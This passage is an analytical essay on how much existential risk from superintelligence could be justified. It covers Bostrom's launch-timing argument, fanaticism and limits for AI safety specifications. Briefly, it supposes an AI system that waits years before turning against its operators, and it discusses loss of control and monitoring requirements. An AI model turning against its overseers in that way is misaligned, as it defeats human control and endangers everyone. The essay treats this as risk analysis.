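The best launch date depends on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are the people with the fewest years left, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner. If a full life is about seventy years and anything beyond that adds little, the young get priority, because a failed launch could deprive them of the full life the old have already had. The best date would then be significantly later.

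Bostrom thinks that people who hold this "full cup" view are confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their next year, but little evidence of how much anyone would value a year in their ninth century, and most of the 1,400 years are of that kind.

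Bostrom also considers people who care about their relatives. A grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Why lasting safety matters less here

Bostrom's version only needs individual death rates to fall, whereas the time-of-perils argument needs lasting safety for civilisation.

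Suppose the existential risk is 0.1% a year both before and after AI. The break-even risk for humanity's survival is then zero. But if AI still slowed ageing as Bostrom assumes, people alive today could expect to live about 580 more years instead of 38, and the break-even risk for them would be 93%. Even if AI raised the yearly existential risk tenfold to 1%, they could expect to live about 93 more years, and their break-even risk would be 59%.

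The gains would not have to last long either. If the treatments worked for only a century and then death rates returned to normal, the cut-off would be about 70%. By comparison, a century of complete safety from existential risk justified a transition risk of only 9.5% when the background risk was 0.1% a year.

This version also does not depend on a time of perils. Even if there were no existential risk without AI, the cut-off would still be 97%, because almost all of the danger to people alive today comes from ageing and disease. The objections that lasting safety is implausible, or that the present is not unusually dangerous, therefore do not refute it. It can still fail if superintelligence does not greatly extend life, or if it is wrong to consider only the people alive now.

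### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom's models do not count the future lives that extinction would prevent. They also leave out people born during a delay, who would gain as much from a successful launch as anyone else. If births matched deaths, as many people would be alive to benefit after a ten-year delay, though not the same people.

Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves the analysis that counts future generations for later work. He also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. But he does not say that a 97% risk would be unacceptable, and the table containing the figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". In a reply to a commenter, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the paper's view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a better view, or one party in a "moral parliament", an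 imaginary assembly in which different ethical theories have votes.

Even a moderate concern for humanity's survival considerably lowers the acceptable risk. With a discount rate of 3%, someone who considers only their own life would accept a risk of up to 44% to launch AI now rather than never. If they also value humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own life, and think humanity would survive without AI, the cut-off falls to 28%. If they value humanity's survival ten times as much, it falls to about 7%.

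### Whether people want this

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that the calculation describes what people want. He imagines asking an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that they would not accept 95%, 20% or even 1%, and that most people would find the question absurd. A defender of the paper might reply that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström considers that paternalism, which he can't support when it could mean a 95% chance that everyone dies.

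Häggström offers no survey, and people's first reaction to a strange question is weak evidence of what they would choose after thinking about it. But the models leave out a lot that people care about. The commenter Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy, the world to survive, and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom answered that the paper covers concern for children, that the wish for the world to survive belongs in the analysis he postponed, and that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now.

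The second answer is a concession on the most important point. The people who want the world not to end are alive today, so their wish should count even in an analysis limited to existing people. It is left out because the analysis counts only how long and how well people live, not because it considers only people alive today.

The commenter habryka compared the paper's standpoint to being willing to kill others to avoid dying. He also noted that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's existence on tiny chances of immortality. The second objection is strong against the undiscounted model, in which a 1% chance of 1,400 years justifies a 25% risk of universal death. With a 3% discount rate, the same chance justifies a risk of less than 1%. The comparison with a killer seems unfair, though. Another commenter replied that many people who devote their lives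 to helping others sincerely hold person-affecting views, because they doubt that creating new happy people matters as much as relieving the suffering of those who already exist.

### The case against delay

One reader defended the paper by arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. As evidence, he cited falling birth rates, the way people save, and governments' failure to reduce emissions. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not judge human extinction uniquely bad. He accepted that most people have some concern for the distant future, but said it would have to be very strong to outweigh their concern about getting Alzheimer's disease or losing their parents.

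On this view, delaying superintelligence harms billions of living people for the sake of people who may never exist. About 62 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay could lead to as many as 620 million deaths that superintelligence might have prevented.

Habryka replied that governments plan decades ahead on climate change and centuries ahead on nuclear waste. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. In Bostrom's models, this would be no loss to them. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the comfort of current citizens than on such long-term problems, and often leave debts to later generations. Both could be right, since people may care much more about their parents than about the distant future and still be horrified at the thought of nobody coming after them.

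Delay can also save the lives of people alive today. In the example with a 50% starting risk and 10% safety progress a year, about 21% of the people now alive would die during a wait of 9.4 years, but the chance that everyone dies would fall by 31 percentage points. Someone alive today who cares only about surviving should want that delay. The case against delay is strongest for pauses that last many decades or in which safety work achieves little.

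### Who would gain and who would lose

The models average over everybody, which can hide large differences between people. Suppose only a tenth of the world's people would get the life-extending treatments. The average person's cut-off would still be 77%, but the other nine-tenths would gain nothing and should refuse any risk. Bostrom mentions that the leading country and the developers might benefit more than others, but leaves the question out of the paper.

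The paper compares ordinary life, long life and death, but the commenter cousin_it argued that if the powerful aligned AI with their own wishes, everyone else might end up in permanent servitude. He considers such outcomes typical of near-misses, in which developers solve most of the alignment problem but not all of it. Another commenter replied that masters would have no economic reason to keep human servants once machines did everything better. A third answered that rulers have often wanted to feel superior, even when it left them worse off. Neither reply gives much evidence about how likely servitude is, but the paper's calculation is sensitive to that probability. If a tenth of successful launches led to 1,400 years of servitude, and each of those years were ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good, launching would lower people's expected welfare even with no risk of extinction.

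### Whether the paper's limits protect its conclusion

Häggström also objects to how Bostrom presents his results. He calls the passage that confines the paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer readers who find the conclusion reckless by saying he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström thinks authors are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when the missing half of the analysis may never appear. He worries that the paper will encourage people such as Amodei to move faster. Kulveit similarly expected people to quote the paper's slogans without its assumptions.

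Bostrom replied that working out the consequences of different theories is normal and healthy in philosophy. His early papers on existential risk did the same for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. When habryka complained that the paper did not state its central assumption prominently, Bostrom pointed to its subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*.

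The subtitle states the restriction, but some of the paper's sentences leave it out. The conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. The PDF on Bostrom's website says it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while the forum copy says only that it is "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, because the claim depends on how much superintelligence would extend life, which nobody has yet been able to test.

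## Whether the argument can justify any level of risk

An obvious suspicion about the time-of-perils argument is that people can use it to justify any risk they like. The objection is that the highest acceptable risk is calculated from inputs nobody can measure well, and that defensible inputs give almost any answer even when the arithmetic is correct. A developer who had already decided to build advanced AI could pick the inputs that permit it.

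### From 0.08% to 99%

The table applies the formulas already derived to estimates and examples from the earlier sections. AI brings the risk close to zero in every row except the last.

| Question | Background risk per year | Other input | Highest acceptable transition risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, or wait for safer AI? | 0.008% (superforecasters, without AI) | Safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year | 0.08% |
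| Now or never, looking a century ahead | 0.008% | None | 0.8% |
| Launch now, or wait for safer AI? | 0.1% | Safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year | 1% |
| Now or never, looking a century ahead | 0.091% (Ord, without AI) | None | 8.7% |
| Now or never, if the dangerous period would end anyway | 0.1% | It would end after 300 years | 26% |
| Now or never, looking a millennium ahead | 0.091% | None | 60% |
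| Now or never, counting every future year equally | 0.1% | Risk after AI is 0.001% a year | 99% |

The last figure is more than a thousand times the first. It is also easy to choose a figure first and then find inputs that produce it. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and near-perfect safety afterwards, a time horizon of 51 years is enough to justify a 5% risk. A horizon of 357 years permits 30%, and one of 2,300 years permits 90%.

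Much of the range, though, comes from comparing launching now with different alternatives, not from uncertainty about the world. The 1% and 99% rows could describe the same world, but the 99% row compares launching now with giving up AI for good. It therefore doesn't give a developer who could wait a reason to launch today. People can tell which comparison applies by looking at the options they have.

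### Why doubt about lasting safety changes so little

One might expect the highest figures to fall once people admit that AI may not bring lasting safety. Suppose that a successful transition lowers the yearly risk to *s* with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves it at *r*. Humanity's expected survival after a successful transition is then *q*/*s* + (1 − *q*)/*r* years, compared with 1/*r* years if nobody builds advanced AI. Building now beats never building when

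*p* < 1 − 1/(*q* · *r*/*s* + 1 − *q*).

| Chance that success brings security (*q*) | Risk falls 10-fold | Risk falls 1,000-fold | Risk falls 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 10% | 47% | 99% | 99.999% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 9.1% | 99% |

If AI might cut the risk a thousandfold, someone who is 99% sure that it won't should still accept a 91% chance of catastrophe. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, a thousandfold cut means a million years of expected survival. A 1% chance of that is worth 10,000 years, ten times what humanity can expect without AI. The threshold falls to 50% only when *q* is about as small as *s*/*r*, here one in a thousand. Even if AI made the world ten times as dangerous in the other 99% of cases, the threshold would still be 90%.

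Even good objections to lasting safety therefore have little effect on this version of the argument unless they show that lasting safety is almost impossible. This is a weakness, because a threshold that is above 90% both for an optimist and for someone nearly certain that the optimist is wrong is of little use in deciding what to do.

The effect depends on counting the distant future. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, lowering *q* from 100% to 10% cuts the threshold from 9.5% to about 1% for someone who looks only a century ahead, and from 63% to 15% for someone who looks a thousand years ahead.

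### Tiny chances of vast value

When a developer gambles at a threshold in the thousandfold column, humanity has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up secure. With *q* at 10%, for example, it has a 1% chance of surviving the transition and then a 10% chance that safety lasts. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of enough value is better than a modest certain good. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that almost certainly kills whoever drinks it, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving them and their loved ones a trillion happy years. The expected gain is 1,000 years, so someone who counts every year equally should drink it.

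Most people would refuse the potion, but it is hard to find a principle that explains why. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works 99.9% of the time. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so its holder will almost certainly die that night.

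Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory gives up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses a gain of any size in order to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

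The formula that counts every future year equally is reckless, because the number of years has no upper limit. But calling the AI gamble fanatical does not refute it, since rejecting fanaticism has problems too. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes judge which gamble is better based on events they cannot affect, such as events in ancient Egypt.

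Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a cut-off. According to *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, the Marquis de Condorcet suggested a cut-off of around one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton a far lower one. None of these cut-offs would rule out a gamble that gives humanity a one-in-a-thousand chance of security.

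Limiting the value of a long future works better. Suppose people discount later years at 0.01% a year, so that a year 10,000 years from now counts about 37% as much as this one. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, even perfect safety makes the future at most eleven times as valuable. The threshold for acceptable AI risk is then 91% if AI is certain to bring security, 50% if the chance is 10%, and 9% if it is 1%. Doubt about lasting safety therefore matters again, but the theory is timid and gives little weight to anything that happens a million years from now.

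Being unsure which theory is right may not prevent recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people become reckless if they give any probability to a reckless theory and handle their uncertainty by the usual method, which multiplies each theory's verdict by its probability and adds up the results. Giving each theory a fixed share of the vote, as in the moral parliament Bostrom mentioned, would avoid this.

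### Whether a small credence is enough

A related dispute concerns how probable the time-of-perils hypothesis must be to affect the conclusion. Yetter-Chappell (2025), in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, argues that a 1% credence in a model with extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99% implies, unless an equally credible possibility cancels them out. He is responding partly to Thorstad (2022), whose *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* called the hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that high existential risk may count against the claim that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Yetter-Chappell replies that a probably false hypothesis can still determine the conclusion, so a sceptic would have to show that it is vanishingly unlikely.

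In a blog post, Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that anyone can name scenarios with enormous stakes, such as one in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He would give that scenario a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The form of the time-of-perils hypothesis that makes the future so valuable also combines several strong claims, such as that risk will fall by four or five orders of magnitude and then stay that low without exception for a million years or more. Thorstad thinks it far from obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000.

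Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to convince people who consider the hypothesis negligible. He finds Shulman's case for lasting stability reasonably plausible, and thinks sceptics can't treat their own starting assumptions as the default that everyone else has to argue against. David Mathers commented that people do not want humanity to die out and will probably keep trying to prevent it, while nobody has a lasting wish for compulsory carols. Wanting safety is far from enough to achieve it, but this difference is a good reason to give lasting safety more than a negligible probability.

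Yetter-Chappell is right about the arithmetic, as the formula above shows, but Thorstad is right that the 1% needs a justification. He recommends raising many separate doubts, each of which removes a zero or so from the estimated value of the long-run future. A thousandfold fall in risk adds at most three zeros, so a few such doubts could remove them. If someone thinks lasting safety must overcome four independent obstacles, with a one-in-ten chance at each, the threshold falls from 99.9% to 99%, 91%, 50% and finally 9%. The real obstacles are partly correlated, so the fall would be smaller.

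Larger promised falls in risk should also be less likely. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a tenfold fall in risk, 1% to a hundredfold fall and 0.1% to a thousandfold fall. The threshold is then 74%. Two more steps in the same pattern raise it to 83%, and adding more brings it ever closer to 100%. If each further tenfold fall is instead a hundred times less likely than the last, the threshold stays at about 50% however many steps are added.

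The second pattern may be closer to the truth, because reducing risk to extremely low levels is very hard. According to Thorstad's (2023) *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the risk per century would have to fall below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years. That is more than 40,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for all dangers except AI.

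A commenter on Yetter-Chappell's essay raised a different objection, that believers in a time of perils must make absurdly confident claims about distant centuries, such as that extinction in the hundredth century has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. The commenter then withdrew it, because the risk need only fall in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of centuries humanity has survived. Humanity's expected future is then unlimited, although no century is implausibly safe. This makes a very long future easier to believe in, but it does not favour building AI, because the risk might fall in the same way without AI.

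### Another route to safety

Yetter-Chappell's reasoning therefore applies to both sides of the AI gamble. If a small chance of a vast future after AI matters enormously, so does a small chance of reaching one without taking the gamble. Let *q*′ be the chance that humanity reaches the same security by a slower or safer route, allowing for the danger on the way. When AI would cut the risk by a very large factor, nearly all the expected value on either side comes from the secure outcomes. Building now then wins if (1 − *p*)*q* is greater than *q*′, so the threshold is about

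1 − *q*′/*q*.

If a successful transition has an 80% chance of bringing security and the slower route has a 60% chance, people should accept a risk of at most 25%. With the slower route available, this threshold does not depend on the ratio *r*/*s*, so assuming a millionfold fall in risk instead of a thousandfold one would not raise it. Without the slower route, the threshold would be 99.9%.

The other route can greatly lower the risk threshold even if it is unlikely to succeed. If AI has a 10% chance of bringing security, a 5% chance of reaching it without AI cuts the threshold from 99% to about 50%. Someone who defends a threshold above 90% must think that all other routes together are less than a tenth as likely to succeed as AI.

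The 60% could represent a programme of treaties and better defences that takes 300 years to complete and then has an 80% chance of working, since humanity has about a 74% chance of surviving 300 years at a background risk of 0.1% a year. The slower route could also be the same AI, built later. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, waiting 39 years gives a 95% chance of getting through, so the threshold for launching now is only 5%. If there is an even chance that the delay collapses and a developer soon launches at 50% risk anyway, the threshold rises to 27.5%, still well below the 50% risk of launching today.

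The charge still holds in a weaker form, because *q*′ is also a guess. With *q* at 80%, a *q*′ of 10% gives a threshold of about 88%, and a *q*′ of 70% gives about 13%. But people who disagree about *q*′ can look at evidence, such as how long arms treaties last and how fast alignment research is improving.

### Repeated gambles

People could reuse the same argument to accept one extinction risk after another, and seven gambles that each carry a 10% risk would leave humanity with about a 48% chance of survival. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, compares accepting extinction risks for the sake of benefits with playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette for a million dollars each. It argues that people should refuse now, because those who accept one such risk will be open to the next, and if they plan to stop later, someone will always persuade them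 to move the stopping point.

The post makes an exception for AI that convincingly lowers the total risk of extinction. A commenter defends this by arguing that, unlike another draw from the urn, successful AI could lead to a safe state in which nobody has to draw again, "so it's all about the alternatives". The commenter thinks literal extinction from anything but AI is very unlikely for many decades, and therefore favours a long pause.

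The defence works only if the gamble is the last, and a developer could say that about each of the seven. The first might be the original superintelligence, the second a far more capable successor needed to control its rivals, and the third a biotechnology needed against new pathogens. Failed promises should make people more sceptical, but scepticism lowers the now-or-never formula's threshold for acceptable risk very slowly. If something has failed to happen *n* times in a row, a simple rule puts its chance of happening next time at 1/(*n* + 2). After six gambles that humanity survived without becoming secure, the seventh would have a 12.5% chance of bringing security. If security means a thousandfold fall in risk, the threshold is still above 99%. It would take nearly 9,000 failed promises to bring it below 10%, and humanity would almost certainly not survive that many gambles.

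A limit on total risk prevents this, but only if people set it in advance. Under a 25% limit, humanity could take two gambles of 10%, for a combined risk of 19%, but not a third, which would raise the total to 27%. If people recalculate after surviving the first two, however, they will count only future risk, and the same limit will allow a third gamble and then a fourth.

Later decision-makers therefore have to keep to a limit they did not choose. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad describes a similar problem between generations. If people today run a one-in-ten risk and the aim is an average of one in a million per generation, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each generation bears only a small part of the loss from extinction and has little power to monitor or punish its successors. An AI system that could hold all later generations to a limit would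 solve the problem, but building it is one of the risks in question.

### Whose danger counts

The inputs also depend on who does the calculation. With safety progress of 10% a year, Binder's launch point, *r*/(*r* + λ), is about 1% when *r* is a 0.1% yearly risk to humanity. But most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about humanity's. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, perhaps in a nuclear war, would launch at a risk of about 9%. A company that regards losing its lead as a catastrophe, and puts the yearly chance of losing it at 30%, would launch at 75%.

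Binder concludes that spreading a safety technique could increase existential risk. Suppose that a careful developer's system has a 5% transition risk and a reckless government's system has 60%. With safety progress of 10% a year, the careful developer reaches 1% and launches after about 16 years, while the government would need 19 years to reach 9%, the risk at which it would launch. The total risk, including the background risk during the wait, is about 2.6%. If the careful developer instead publishes a technique at the start that cuts the government's risk from 60% to 9%, the government launches at once, and the total risk is 9%.

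This happens only because the careful developer would otherwise have launched first and presumably prevented the government from launching. If the government were alone, the technique would do no harm, since the government would launch at about 9% either way. The example is a reason to think about who receives a safety technique and when, but not a general reason to keep safety research secret.

People can also fool themselves about the argument's inputs. Häggström writes that intelligence does not protect anyone from motivated reasoning, and thinks Amodei wants to press ahead more out of ambition than for money. Amodei's later call for a slower pace is some evidence against that view of his motives. Still, the people best placed to estimate the transition risk often have the most to gain from a launch.

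### What the argument still rules out

Defenders can reply that every cost-benefit calculation depends on its inputs, including those for preventing existential catastrophe. Thorstad's *Three mistakes* discusses a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. They estimated that saving a year of life would cost between about 13 cents and $1,600, depending on how they estimated the risk. When Thorstad added a total existential risk of 20% a century, the range became $50 to $625,000. If a wide range of answers could refute an argument, it would also refute much of the case for preventing pandemics.

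The argument also rules out some choices regardless of the other inputs. No transition risk is worth taking for humanity's long-run survival if AI leaves the yearly risk no lower than before, or if another route is at least as likely to bring security. The option of waiting rules out more. If safety progress reduces the transition risk by 10% a year, launching at a 25% risk makes sense only if the background risk is above about 3.3% a year, which is 37 times Ord's estimate of the risk from sources other than AI. Launching at a 50% risk would require a background risk above 10% a year, and at that level humanity would probably not last seven years.

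Several conditions would make the argument harder to abuse:

- People compare launching now with the best realistic alternative, including a later launch, and not only with giving up AI forever.
- They choose the inputs before they calculate the threshold, and leave the danger from AI itself out of the background risk.
- They defend the probability of lasting safety with evidence, and lower it as the promised fall in risk gets larger.
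- They set one limit for the whole series of dangerous steps.
- They use the risk to humanity rather than to one country or company, and people who would not profit from a launch check the estimates.

The objection that the argument can justify any level of risk succeeds against the now-or-never comparison that counts every future year equally. It permits risks above 90% even when the chance of a thousandfold fall in danger is only 1%, so it can't be used to distinguish reasonable gambles from reckless ones. Bostrom's figure of 97% acceptable risk for people alive today comes from the same kind of comparison.

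If the comparison includes the option of waiting, the objection that the argument can justify any level of risk shows only that its answer is imprecise. If the background risk is between 0.008% and 0.1% a year, and safety work removes between 5% and 30% of the remaining danger each year, launching becomes better than waiting in the model once the risk from AI falls to somewhere between about 0.03% and 2%. That range is wide, but none of it supports a launch at 10%. To justify launching at 10%, a developer would have to show that safety work had nearly stopped reducing the danger and was unlikely to recover. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, that means removing about 0.9% or less of the remaining danger each year.

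## Using the argument to set a limit in an AI safety specification

A safety specification sets the highest chance of catastrophe, *x*, that one particular system may carry, and its developer would have to prove that the system's risk stays below *x*. The highest transition risk that humanity should accept is a different number, because it covers the whole change to a world with advanced AI. Deriving *x* from it takes several steps, and nearly all of them lower the number.

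The limit should start from the launch point that accounts for the option to wait, about 1% in the earlier example, rather than from the much higher break-even risk. That 1% has to cover every way the transition could fail, including misuse, a rival developer's system and a permanent tyranny run by whoever controls the AI, so only part of it can go to any one system.

### Dividing a total allowance

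If people accept a total risk of 1% and expect developers to deploy 100 dangerous systems, an equal split limits each system to a risk of 0.01%. If every system meets that limit, the total risk stays within 1% even if the systems tend to fail together, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

The total risk grows quickly if developers apply the whole limit to every release. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes this point about a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk that a person would accept from continued AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He gives a short version of the time-of-perils argument, that many other things threaten to wipe humanity out and the hope that AI will prevent them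 is worth the 2%. But if OpenAI may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, it may presumably take another with GPT-6, and other companies may do the same. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 would have to stay below about 0.06%.

Dividing the allowed risk equally among systems is rarely best. The time-of-perils argument justifies accepting risk only to end other dangers, and a new chatbot or coding agent doesn't end them. People might instead allow 0.9% for the one system meant to protect humanity and 0.001% for each of the 99 others. Developers can argue that ordinary releases fund the research that leads to the protective system. This is true of some releases, but a company could claim it about any product.

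Nobody knows in advance how many systems there will be. One rule that needs no forecast gives each new system a tenth of the remaining allowance. The first system gets 0.1% and the second 0.09%. The total never exceeds 1%, but the 44th system gets only about 0.001%. The rule needs a definition of a new system, or developers will describe major upgrades as minor updates.

Some of the allowance has to cover interactions between subsystems. *Safety Cases* (2024) explains how developers could argue that an AI system is safe by first showing that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then showing the same for subsystems acting together. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a risk budget for a single system, divided into maximums for its datasets, hardware and models. Operators keep re-estimating how much of the budget each component is using, so they can notice if the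 system becomes more dangerous after approval.

Separate limits for different hazards leave developers less freedom than one combined limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American rocket launches. Operators used to face separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million later replaced them. The total hardly changed, but an operator could now use most of it on one hazard. Under a combined limit for AI, a developer with excellent protection against biological misuse could take a larger risk of losing control. That would be efficient if the two risk estimates were equally reliable, but the estimate for loss of control is likely to be less reliable.

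### One-time limits and yearly limits

Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. The unit matters a great deal for AI. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. Suppose a regulator applied this figure to every hour that each copy of an AI system runs. A million copies running continuously would total 8.76 billion hours a year, so the rule would allow an existential catastrophe about every six weeks.

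A specification needs a one-time risk limit for the launch and a yearly limit for the time afterwards. A system that meets a one-time limit of 0.1% could still carry a 0.1% risk in every later year, which adds up to about 9.5% over a century.

A limit can also miss harm that occurs after the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues observe that a 12-month period would suit companies' yearly planning but miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. A system that waited three years before turning against its operators would also meet a one-year limit. Regulators could reduce this problem by counting loss of control itself as a violation, since it may happen long before anyone dies.

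### Harms that the world model leaves out

A verifier's bound holds only for the routes to catastrophe that the world model represents. Suppose the verifier proves a bound of 0.01%, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits an important route and, if it does, a 10% chance that the system causes a catastrophe by that route. The omission adds 0.1% to the risk, ten times the proven bound. Better proofs would barely help, because even a proven bound of zero would lower the total only from 0.11% to 0.1%.

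Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* praises them for investigating the danger until the evidence could support a decision. Häggström is more critical, noting that their report, which he dates to 1946, ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The physicists correctly concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite, but they knew they might be wrong. They also knew from physics which reactions to examine, while nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligent system might do.

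Specifying less could make the task easier. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, hopes that people can describe the absence of catastrophe without describing everything they value, much as someone can protect their hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels without understanding music. He expects such a specification to keep people safe for a few weeks, until they find a better solution. That might be long enough for a launch, but the time-of-perils argument needs safety for centuries or longer.

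### Proposed limits

Dalrymple has also stated the standard without a number. He wants an AI system that helps people end the period of acute risk by ethical means, without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. The limit this implies depends on what counts as the status quo. Excluding AI, the risk over a century is about 8.7% by Ord's estimates and about 0.8% by the superforecasters'. Dalrymple compares a strategy with what AI developers would otherwise do, so his baseline includes other people's AI. That baseline is reasonable for a single developer, but Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

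Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, propose a much stricter limit. They think the benefits of AI could justify the risks only if the risks were negligible, for example under 0.001% a century, and that people should develop AI slowly until the risks are that low. They answer the objection that humanity loses a galaxy with every year of delay by saying that it could lose the whole cosmos if it went extinct.

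Their reply leaves out the danger during the delay. Suppose the transition risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If 0.001% is a one-time limit, people would wait about 108 years to launch. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the transition would be about 90%, compared with 95% if people launched once the transition risk fell to 1%. At the superforecasters' background risk of 0.008% a year, that chance would be 99.1% under the strict limit and 99.4% with the best launch date. So the strict limit lowers humanity's chance of survival by much only if humanity is in a time of perils.

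*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who reasons that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of only 0.1%. If the risk is instead 10%, the figure the same article attributes to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, AI is at least ten million times too dangerous.

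| Proposal | Limit | Expected deaths if the limit were fully used and every catastrophe killed everyone alive |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2% | 160 million |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 0.001% a century | 80,000 |
| Russell | One in 100 million to one in a billion | 80 to 8 |

Häggström similarly calculates that a risk of one in a million gives 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks the figure deserves serious weight, but he doesn't rely on it alone, because multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss leads to the same paradoxes as fanaticism. He declines to name his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

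Ordinary safety rules can't simply replace these proposals. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators limit each person's yearly risk of death from a hazard to one in a million. An AI with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone would meet that limit. Regulators often add stricter limits for accidents that kill many people, but for an accident with 1,000 deaths, these range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion.

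### What companies and governments use in 2026

Companies mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, a phrase that does not specify an acceptable probability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

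*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommended that one company state the greatest risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. It scored the company 7% for setting a risk tolerance because the company's framework only implied one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used to describe help with biological weapons, are too vague to enforce consistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that many developers measure only the risk a model adds to a baseline (marginal risk), and that they choose different baselines.

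Some AI laws and a draft bill from Anthropic specify how severe an outcome must be, but not how likely it may be. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that some laws define a critical incident or risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic's bill would let the American government block a model only when at least 50 people faced imminent death or serious harm, or when the model threatened at least $1 billion in property damage, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

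In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level, starting with evidence that they can monitor their systems' behaviour. Regulators could raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved. Such a rule might be easier to check than a probability, but someone would still have to judge how much risk remains at each level.

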